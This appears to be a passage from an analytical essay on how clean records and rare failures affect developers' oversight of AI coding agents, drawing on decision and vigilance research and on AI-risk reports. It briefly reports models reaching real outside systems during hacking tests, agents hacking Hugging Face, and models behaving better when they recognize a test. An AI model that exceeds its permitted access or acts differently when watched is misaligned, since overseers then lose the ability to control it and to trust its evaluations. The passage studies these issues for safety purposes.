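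But an idea this flexible is hard to test, and Erev and Marx say they don't offer it as a theory with testable predictions. Narrower versions can be fitted to data. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, got the best fit to their results by treating situations as similar when the last four outcomes were the same. Other researchers doubt that patterns matter so much. *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)*, a reply to Plonsky and Teodorescu, attributes the variation in people's choices to uncertainty about their own preferences. Szollosi and colleagues found that people think another loss is unlikely just after one and increasingly likely as harmless rounds go by. The wave fits this finding too, since that mistaken belief could produce a delayed reaction even if people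 don't search for similar cases.

The wave may not appear in some uses of agents. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) found that rare losses produce it when people see the payoffs of both options, but not when they see only the payoff of the option they chose. The paper attributes this partly to the "hot stove effect", in which people who suffer a loss avoid that option and so miss the harmless outcomes that would have changed their minds. A developer who keeps using an agent and only decides which prompts to read is closer to seeing both payoffs, while one who stops using the agent after an accident sees only the result of their own choice.

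### Rival models

The idea that recent outcomes count most has a more careful version, which does without a store of memories. A person keeps one running value for each option and adjusts it after every outcome:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest outcome.

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the value of skipping a check has reached 1 after a long harmless spell, and then the loss of 30 occurs. With α at 0.9, the value drops to −26.9, but two harmless runs bring it back above zero and the developer starts skipping again. With α at 0.05, the value drops only to −0.55 and takes nine harmless runs to rise above zero. The developer does not improve with long experience in either case, because old outcomes keep fading as new ones arrive. This model therefore leads to the same conclusion about experience, but for a different reason.

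Researchers have tried both kinds of model on the same 246 people. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), participants chose repeatedly between a fairly safe option and two riskier ones, which usually paid more but occasionally lost 20 points. In *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation* (2021), Spektor and Wulff then fitted the running-value model to each person. About 64% had very low learning rates and 32% had very high ones. Both groups turned to the safe option immediately after a 20-point loss. The fast learners' added caution was gone by the next choice, while the slow learners remained more cautious for at least two more choices. If Spektor and Wulff are right, the people who tend to disregard a rare loss are concentrated in about a third of the population.

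In *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) replied by comparing the two models with the same rule for random errors. They used each person's choices in some versions of the task to predict that person's choices in another. Random recall predicted better for 157 of the 246 people (64%). The researchers also measured how much more likely people were to choose an option that had just given the best result. The typical difference was 16 percentage points, close to what random recall predicts, whereas the running-value model predicts 41. The separate group of fast learners may be partly an artifact, because people repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time, and simulations showed that such repetition distorts the running-value model's estimates much more than the random-recall model's.

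This evidence favors random recall but doesn't settle how small the samples are. Samples of three outcomes fitted best in Mason and colleagues' experiment, while Erev and colleagues' estimates for whole groups were 10 to 20. Spektor and Wulff note that the small-sample models in the original analysis used 24 to 47, and that the best model overall averaged in the predictions of one that uses every outcome. The difference between 3 and 47 matters a lot for a loss with a 10% chance, but hardly at all for a failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance, because even 47 runs picked at random would include no failure 95% of the time.

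Gonzalez and Dutt (2011), in *Instance-Based Learning*, propose a model that lies between the two. People store each experience as an instance and value an option by averaging its past outcomes, giving more weight to recent or frequent ones because they come to mind more easily. A rare loss carries little weight because it is usually old and there are few instances of it in memory. This is close to reliance on small samples, since a few accessible memories largely determine the option's value. But if memories only fade, a loss should have its greatest effect at once, so the basic model doesn't predict the wave. Plonsky and Erev report that their similarity-based model reproduced the wave and outperformed the leading models on data from a 2010 prediction tournament.

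A different kind of explanation is altered probability weighting, in which people take in all the outcomes they have seen but give the rare ones less weight than their frequency warrants. In the example of the skipped check, skipping would seem worthwhile only if the 5% chance of loss had a weight below 1/31, or about 0.032. Prospect theory's usual formula for described losses gives it a weight of about 0.11. When Hau and colleagues refitted the formula to the sampled choices in the founding experiment, they got about 0.06, still slightly more than the true probability. Hertwig cites another team whose fit did imply underweighting, and Wulff and colleagues found the wider literature similarly divided. A fixed weight also doesn't explain why people's caution rises and falls after a loss.

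Another serious rival to the small-sample explanation is that people average every outcome they have seen and choose the option with the higher average. This rule was among the four best of the 16 models that Hau and colleagues compared. If people followed it with agents, long experience would correct the error, as the last row of the table shows. But someone who clicks 15 times and averages all 15 outcomes is still relying on a small sample, so free sampling is a poor test of which explanation is right. Long series of choices provide better evidence, and models based on small samples won four competitions to predict people's behavior in them. Erev, the main advocate of the small-sample explanation, helped run those competitions, but he and his colleagues had set them up to compare running-value models and were surprised by the result.

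### When a small sample is the right one

Small samples often lead to good decisions. Hertwig and Pleskac simulated choices between 1,000 pairs of random gambles and found that seven draws from each option were enough to pick the better one 81% of the time. Going from 10 draws to 20 improved accuracy by only two percentage points. However, the probabilities in those gambles were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and none of the gambles involved losses, so the simulation did not test rare disasters. In the example of the skipped check, someone who relies on a sample of five picks the worse option 77% of the time.

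A stronger defense of relying on a few past cases is that the world changes. In Erev's thought experiment, one option always pays 0 and the other repeats the sequence −1, −1, −1, +2. After 15 rounds, the second option has lost an average of 0.4 points per round. Almost anyone would still choose it in round 16, because the last three results were all −1 and a win followed each earlier run of three losses. That choice is correct, even though it rests on only three precedents. Plonsky and colleagues showed that in many changing environments, people would do better to rely only on past cases that followed the same sequence of outcomes than on the most recent cases.

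Agents change regularly. A new model may avoid its predecessor's mistakes but make others, so runs from last year can be misleading, and a developer has reason to give them little weight. Konstantinidis and colleagues (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, found that giving more weight to recent outcomes helped people adapt when the payoffs changed. Participants also noticed more easily when a risky option was getting worse than when it was getting better, and noticing deterioration is more useful for someone overseeing an agent.

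But discarding old runs leaves few from which to learn about rare failures. Suppose an agent gets a new model every two months and a developer starts ten runs each working day, or about 400 runs per model. Even a developer who remembered all 400 perfectly would have a 67% chance of seeing no failure of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If an update had raised the rate to that level from 1 in 5,000, about two in three developers would see no such failure before the next update. The update may also leave much of the danger unchanged, since a new model doesn't create a missing backup or remove the agent's access to a production server.

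## What can a clean record tell a user or a developer?

Suppose a coding agent does serious damage in one session out of 2,000, a session being one run of the agent from the first instruction to the finished work. A developer who starts three sessions every working day gets through about 750 in a year. The chance that none of them does serious damage is

(1 − 1/2,000)⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.69,

so about 69% of such developers finish the year with a clean record. That would be true even if they remembered every session, so the small samples people draw from memory have nothing to do with it.

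Whether these developers then check too little depends on what a careful person would conclude from the same 750 sessions, how much effort a check takes, and what it catches.

### What 750 clean sessions rule out

An agent that failed in one session out of 100 would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of producing a record this good. An agent that failed in one session out of 250 would have a 5% chance. By a common convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time, so the developer can rule out rates above 1 in 250, or 0.4%.

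The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*, and the approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The bound is a pessimistic limit and can be far above the true rate, which in this example is eight times lower.

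To get a best estimate, the developer also needs a prior, which is a belief about the failure rate held before the first session. Klingebiel and Zhu's prior is that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *n* clean sessions, it gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1 in 752. But that prior is hard to defend for a coding agent, because it implies a 50% chance that the first session ends in disaster, and nobody would install such a program.

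A developer who has read some test results might instead start from an estimate of 1 in 10,000, held about as firmly as if they had watched 10,000 sessions and seen one failure. After 750 clean sessions, the estimate becomes 1 in 10,750. The two priors lead to estimates that differ by a factor of 14 after the same year, and the year's record doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

A year of safe use is strong evidence that an agent doesn't fail often, but weak evidence about whether it is safe enough to leave unchecked. Suppose the developer initially considers failure rates of 1 session in 200 and 1 in 20,000 equally likely. After 750 clean sessions, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 2%. If the higher rate is instead 1 in 2,000, the same record only lowers its probability to 42%.

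### When a check is worth its cost

The condition for reading a prompt applies equally to reviewing a whole session. Rearranged, it says that checking pays when

*p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a review takes a few minutes, costs $5 in developer time, and always catches a serious failure that would otherwise cost $50,000. Reviewing every session then saves money if the agent fails seriously more than once in 10,000 sessions. The agent in the example fails five times as often, so each $5 review prevents $25 in losses on average.

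By the rule of three, a user would need about 30,000 sessions without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At three sessions a day, that would take about 27 years.

A 95% bound is stricter than the decision requires. The average loss is proportional to *p*, so a developer who cares only about average costs should compare the threshold with their best estimate of *p*. If they start by assuming that all rates are equally likely, that estimate falls to 1 in 10,000 after about 10,000 clean sessions, which still takes 13 years. A developer with good reason to start from an estimate of 1 in 20,000 doesn't need to check. For failures this rare, what people have reason to believe before they start matters far more than anything they can learn from their own use. A developer whose business would not survive the loss should count it as more than $50,000,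 which lowers the threshold.

The calculation changes a lot when the check is poor. Someone who skims a long list of file changes may miss most of the dangerous ones.

| Share of failures the check catches | Checking pays if failures are more common than | Average saving from a $5 check when the rate is 1 in 2,000 | Clean sessions needed to put the rate below the threshold with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
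| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | $25.00 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | $12.50 | 15,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 2,000 | $5.00 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | $2.50 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 200 | $0.50 | 600 |

A developer whose review catches one failure in ten spends $5 to save $2.50. Dropping the review is sensible, unless it also finds enough ordinary bugs to cover the difference. The decision therefore depends heavily on how many dangerous actions human reviewers catch, which researchers have measured.

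Dropping a weak check doesn't reduce the danger. Without any check, the agent in the example costs its user an average of $25 a session, or $18,750 a year, in losses that mostly haven't happened yet. A developer who is right to stop skimming still has good reason to look for better protection.

### Luck, underweighting and justified trust

Three hypothetical developers use this agent, which fails in 1 session in 2,000. Each has had 750 clean sessions and has stopped reviewing the agent's work.

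One developer has a clean record through luck, as do most other users. This developer's review would have caught any failure, but none occurred. Published tests put the failure rate at 1 in 20,000, and a year without failures gave the developer no reason to doubt that figure. The figure is too low, so the developer underweights the risk despite reasoning soundly. An accurate figure would correct the mistake.

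Another developer can also catch every failure and, when asked, estimates the chance of one at about 1 in 750. That is 13 times the probability at which checking becomes worthwhile, but the developer still doesn't check. The mistake is in how the developer uses the record, and it isn't obvious that better data would help.

The remaining developer keeps good backups, so even a serious failure costs only $1,000. Checking would save money only if failures were more common than 1 in 200, and 750 clean sessions are enough to rule that out, so this developer is justified in being less cautious.

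The lucky developer illustrates sampling error, while the one who ignores a fair estimate resembles the laboratory participants who show a gap even without sampling error. In *Beware of black swans*, De Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014) suggest that this remaining gap may depend less on experience itself than on how people take in the information. In experiments they cite, people read about a gamble on a 12-sided die. Some read a one-line summary of the winning numbers, while others read a list of what each face would pay. The list led to choices much like those people make from experience. If this finding carries over to AI agents, a developer who scrolls through a log of 750 harmless sessions may worry less than one who reads "failure rate: up to 1 in 250," although both have the same information.

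To tell the three developers apart, an observer would need to know the agent's real failure rate, the share of failures a review would catch, the size of the loss, and each developer's own estimate of the risk. The observer should ask each developer about the session they are about to leave unchecked, because people may judge each case separately, as most participants in Szollosi and colleagues' study did.

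### When old sessions stop counting

The rule of three assumes that every session carries the same risk. Real sessions vary in risk, and the dangerous ones are often a small minority. If the agent edited ordinary files in 740 sessions and worked on a live database in 10, the developer has only 10 clean sessions with databases. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate in those sessions is about 26%.

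New permissions can change the decision even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose the developer with good backups gives the agent access to a production server, where a mistake could cost $50,000. The threshold for checking falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000, so a record that used to be long enough is now far too short. The old record may also hide bad behavior that had no consequences, such as a failed attempt to reach a forbidden server.

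Such a change can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Earlier tests in a properly sealed environment couldn't have ruled out this damage, because the models would have had no way to reach outside systems.

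With a new model, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the old record. The old record is still useful evidence if the new model resembles the old one and does the same work. One rough method is to count each old session as a fraction of a new one. If ten old sessions count as one new one, the year's 750 count as 75, and the upper bound rises from 0.4% to 4%. The fraction is a guess, and a bad guess makes the bound unreliable.

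Companies face the same problem when they assess their own models. In 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models only within a specified scope. Few users set such a limit on what they infer from their own record.

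Users easily overlook that a clean record also depends on their own checking. Suppose the developer refused three destructive commands during the year. The record looks clean because no damage occurred, but without the checks there would have been three failures in 750 sessions, or one in 250. A developer who takes the clean record as a reason to stop checking may let the next destructive command through.

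### Pooling millions of sessions

AI companies can learn far more than any user can. A thousand developers who each run three sessions a day produce 30,000 sessions in ten working days. In a million sessions, an agent that fails once in 2,000 would fail about 500 times, enough to show which tasks and permissions are the most dangerous. If a company found no failures in a million sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in a million.

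That figure assumes the company would have noticed every failure, which is unlikely. The company may see in a log that an agent deleted a folder, but not whether the user wanted it deleted. If a company notices only a fraction *s* of failures, the upper bound becomes 3/(*s* × *n*). If it notices one in 100, a million apparently clean sessions are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which is three times the rate at which a perfect $5 check would pay for itself.

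A large search can still miss incidents, as Anthropic's review of its hacking tests shows. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

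The scan found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four is a small test. A scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and this scan's designers already knew what those four looked like. But even a scan that poor would have only about a 0.2% chance of missing all of ten further incidents, if it missed them independently. The search is therefore good evidence that there were not many more break-ins of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about damage that leaves no trace of internet access, which the first pass did not look for.

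Safeguards can also have unnoticed gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that Anthropic had recently disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous material, covering chemical and biological weapons. The gap would partly explain a lack of alarms during those months.

Many failures also happen in settings that no company is monitoring, so they become known only if someone reports them. The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which had indexed more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses by October 2025. Hoffmann (2025) used it in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* to work out how AI systems cause harm, and argues that comprehensive incident reporting is a critical policy tool. But the database relies on journalism, so it overrepresents attention-grabbing cases. If a developer loses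 a week's work and tells only a colleague, the loss will not appear in it.

A list of incidents also leaves out the total number of sessions. Twenty reports of deleted databases would be alarming if they came from 10,000 sessions and rather encouraging if they came from 10 billion. Public reports can alert users to a kind of failure they had never thought of, but they can't show how often it happens. To estimate that, someone would have to combine the reports with the companies' usage figures.

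Pooling helps least with failures that strike many users at once. If there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each day that a faulty update makes the agent destroy files for every user, a company with a million users has a 69% chance of getting through 750 days without such a failure. A single developer had the same chance of getting through 750 separate sessions. The company's hundreds of millions of clean sessions count as no more than 750 observations, because every user is exposed to the same event on the same day. If the risk arises only when an update is released, the company has even fewer observations. After 20 harmless updates, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one is disastrous is about 14%.

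### No disaster so far

The hardest failures to rule out are those that have never happened to anyone. AI companies now publish arguments that such failures, on a far larger scale than a lost database, are unlikely. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The report based its conclusion partly on experience with earlier models, which it took as evidence that severe, hidden misalignment was unlikely in newer ones. It also listed as a limitation that models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case that experience would be a poor guide.

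A lack of past catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 5% a year, which almost anyone would call high, there would still be an 86% chance of three years without a catastrophe. An argument that the risk is low therefore needs other evidence, such as tests of what the models can do and searches for signs that they have bad intentions.

METR examined that evidence in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a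 higher risk if there had been one.

That last doubt is the most damaging, and the reason applies to any clean record. Suppose an assessment concludes "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after reading that conclusion, put the chance of low risk at only 54%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test's sensitivity matters more than its result. Models can make the problem worse if they recognize a test and behave better during it. In March, METR (2026) had disagreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly over how sensitive the company's alignment tests were.

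METR's reason for agreeing may not apply to later models. Like an agent without access to the production server, a model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe will have a clean record, but the next release may be strong enough to cause one. Anthropic had already raised its own rating from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to the same commentary, although no such catastrophe had occurred in the meantime.

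The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote but did neither. Examples left out of the public version gave them the impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

An absence of reports can be useful evidence when the event would be hard to miss. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the company's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. That inference is reasonable because such an achievement would probably have made news, though quiet sabotage of a few experiments would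 not. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey, a small mistake of the kind that makes a clean record misleading.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can yet put a reliable limit on these larger risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months. Benton (2026) wrote *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* shortly after hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Benton thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has had no incident as severe. Benton was about to join METR at the time and offers this as a personal judgment, but a careful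 user should likewise judge that 750 clean sessions are partly a matter of luck.

Better access should help METR, but not necessarily anyone else. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

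## How well do people monitor machines that almost never fail?

Psychologists have found that when people supervise flight automation, read mammograms or inspect luggage, they often miss a larger share of the problems when problems are rarer.

Their experiments also suggest reasons other than underweighting that a developer might stop catching dangerous commands. The developer may be complacent and busy with other work. They may read every command but miss the dangerous ones because dangerous ones rarely appear. Or they may have seen the same prompt so often that they no longer notice it.

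### Complacency in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centered while also moving fuel between tanks by hand. Meanwhile, a computer watched four gauges and corrected faults. When the computer missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

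Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. The researchers had told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable.

People with the alternating computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the steady computer caught significantly fewer from the second block on. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped catching faults. People used to the steady computer then improved, but still did worse than the others.

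Whether the steady computer caught 14 faults or 9 made no clear difference. When it caught 9, participants had seven faults to deal with every ten minutes. Those failures weren't rare, so underweighting of rare events can't explain why people missed them. Steadiness seems to have mattered more than the failure rate, although the 24 participants were split into four groups of only about six.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. When participants had other tasks besides watching the gauges, they became worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes if the computer's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When they had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently with either kind of computer. A developer who answers email while the agent works, unlike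 one who sits and watches it, is in much the same position as the participants with other tasks.

The busy participants may not have been complacent, in the sense of checking too little. The 1992 instructions were to focus on the other two jobs, and a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds. They got feedback only for correct responses, so someone who rarely looked at the gauges would have seen few signs of trouble. But people with the steady computer did no better than the rest at tracking or fuel management, so they gained nothing measurable by neglecting the gauges.

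Briefly doing the task by hand seems to help people notice automation failures. In an experiment by Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996), participants detected few automation failures in their first 40 minutes. Those who then did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes caught significantly more failures once the automation resumed. They had presumably dealt with many faults in those ten minutes, so the improvement could come from practice, renewed attention or a reminder that things go wrong.

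Wrong advice from a machine can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Some of each drop occurs because correct suggestions help. An agent that almost never fails would also make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, but the experiment does show that people can come to trust a system after only a little good advice.

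### Dangers that seldom appear

Someone can examine every case and still miss the dangerous ones. People are more likely to miss a target when few cases contain one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in the laboratory in 2005. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

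*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's screening workflow. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

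The two readings differed in more than prevalence. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and flagging a scan had no consequences for a patient, which may have made them more willing to flag. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also point out that no experiment could avoid this flaw, since radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

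Part of the effect is sensible. Suppose a feature is 20 times as common among dangerous commands as among harmless ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, a command with this feature is 95% likely to be dangerous. If only one command in 2,000 is dangerous, the probability is about 1%, and a reader who thinks "probably fine" is right. Approving the command would still be a mistake if refusing it cost 50 cents and the possible damage were $20,000, because a 1% chance of that damage is an average loss of $200. Researchers describe searchers as shifting their criterion, meaning that they give up the search sooner and want stronger evidence before raising an alarm. A reader who does this may judge the probability correctly but fail to allow for the stakes.

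Higher stakes only partly make up for rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when finding them earned a larger reward, but how common a target was influenced people more than its reward when the two conflicted.

Attention may matter more than the criterion. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a developer who reads the 300th harmless command of the week may take in the words without thinking about them.

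How well people search also depends partly on what they have seen recently, much like the choices they make from experience. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners examined X-rays of five sets of bags. They were better at spotting weapons in the fourth set, which contained many, and stayed better in the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

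Most of these targets are still far more common than serious agent failures. Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer ones in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. For an agent that does $50,000 of damage once in 2,000 sessions, the $5 review considered earlier would save an average of $23 at the higher detection rate but only $6.75 at the lower one, barely covering its cost. Agent failures also come in many kinds, each rarer than failures overall, so a developer who has learned to spot a reckless deletion may never have seen a password written to a public log.

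A second reviewer may not help much, depending on how the reviewers combine their judgments. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which individual labelers missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Adding more labelers did not reduce the group's misses, because most of the group made the same mistake. If each of three reviewers independently missed 60% of dangerous commands, a majority vote would miss 65%. Blocking a command whenever any of them objected would cut that to 22% but cause more false alarms.

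People may also spend less time looking when they have AI support. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists spent 13 seconds on each exam with AI support and 21 without it. With AI, their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 7% lower, but they also raised fewer false alarms. The set contained many cancers, and even without AI, the radiologists caught a markedly larger share of them than the original screeners had in the same exams.

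Studies of AI agents suggest that reviewers miss many errors even in experiments not designed to make failures especially rare. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because their generic checks weren't suited to finding them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy.

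### Warnings that people stop seeing

People can begin to habituate to warnings almost immediately. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in visual areas dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning.

In a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed 15 people the same 40 warnings, four times each, on five consecutive days, and tracked their eyes and brain activity. People's eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 places per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. The researchers also mixed in new images, which let them separate habituation from ordinary tiredness.

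They then tested what people do on their own phones. For three weeks, students chose and installed three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The share of apps asking for these permissions that students rejected fell from 87% to 55% when the warning always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% when its appearance kept changing.

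More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the danger the students came to ignore was common. But nothing bad happened to students who accepted one, because the researchers had checked that the apps were safe. The students were getting used to the warnings and also seeing that accepting them caused no harm, and either could have made them less careful.

The changing warnings help separate these explanations. Both groups faced the same permissions and harmless outcomes, so the 21-point difference at the end probably comes from how the warnings looked. Both groups also started at 87%, so the new designs weren't simply more frightening. The 11-point decline in the group that saw changing warnings could reflect harmless outcomes, boredom with the study or leftover habituation.

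Afterwards, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average. They still believed the permissions were dangerous, just as Barron and Yechiam's participants overestimated the risk of a gamble they kept choosing. We therefore can't tell habituation from underweighting by how worried a developer says they are about agents.

A break of a day or more from the warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a risky app, though this estimate is imprecise. Underweighting rare failures doesn't easily explain this recovery, because the student has seen just as many harmless outcomes after the break as before it.

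### Telling the causes apart

A developer might start to see fewer approval prompts while the agent continues to do no harm, or might read a detailed account of an agent that destroyed someone else's files. The experiments suggest that the developer's reaction in each case would depend on why they had become less careful.

| Cause | Fewer prompts, still no harm | Reading about a failure | What else would point to this cause |
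|---|---|---|---|
| Underweighting | No recovery, and perhaps less checking as the clean record grows | More caution at first, which fades with further safe runs | The user deliberately gives the agent wider permissions |
| Complacency | No recovery if the user fills the time with other work | Little lasting change while the workload stays the same | The user catches more when the agent is their only task |
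| Low prevalence | Recovery only if a larger share of the remaining prompts is dangerous | Little change, unless the account teaches the user what to look for | The user reads the command and still misses the danger |
| Habituation | At least partial recovery | Little change while the prompt looks the same | The user reads more when the prompt looks different |

The predictions about reading are extrapolations, and they don't distinguish the causes very well. Participants in the flight simulator knew that the computer made mistakes, and the students with the app store knew which permissions to refuse, but this knowledge didn't stop the decline. Knowledge probably wouldn't stop underweighting either, because in the experiments by Erev, Ert and colleagues, harmless outcomes made a gamble more attractive even to people who could see its exact odds. The effects would differ mainly in the first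 few days, when someone who underweights failures should become more cautious in every decision about the agent, including which files it can access. A habituated user might change those settings too, but should soon go back to approving familiar prompts without reading them.

A reduction in prompts is more informative, but products rarely remove prompts at random. They usually stop asking for approval of harmless commands, so more of the remaining prompts involve dangerous ones. Habituation and low prevalence both predict better checking in that case, but a sensible developer would check more carefully anyway. A cleaner comparison would be between the same developer's behavior before and after a two-week holiday, with the same agent and the same kinds of command. Habituation predicts more careful reading on the first day back, while underweighting predicts no change. But the developer might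 read slowly only because they had forgotten where the project stood.

Changes in settings provide a different kind of evidence, because neither habituation nor the low-prevalence effect directly explains why someone would decide to turn approval prompts off. A habituated user keeps pressing "approve" without taking in the words, and the low-prevalence effect concerns what people overlook while searching. Underweighting rare failures would explain the decision, but so would justified trust or irritation at being interrupted.

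The causes can also reinforce one another. A developer who underweights failures has less reason to put other work aside, and divided attention made people miss faults in the simulator.

The share of prompts that users approve is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. If one command in 20,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command would approve 99.995% of prompts, and one who never reads them would approve 100%. How long each prompt stays open is a better measure, though it overstates attention when the user has stepped away.

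## Do users of AI agents become less careful as safe use accumulates?

Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission about twice as often as new users do, and people who review agents' code approve more of it as the months pass. Both changes could mean that a clean record leads people to underweight rare failures, but they could also occur because agents have improved, people are tired of prompts, or the more cautious users have left.

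### Experienced users turn off the prompts

In its February study, Anthropic grouped Claude Code sessions by how many the user had already run. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users who had always wanted auto-approve but took a while to find the setting.

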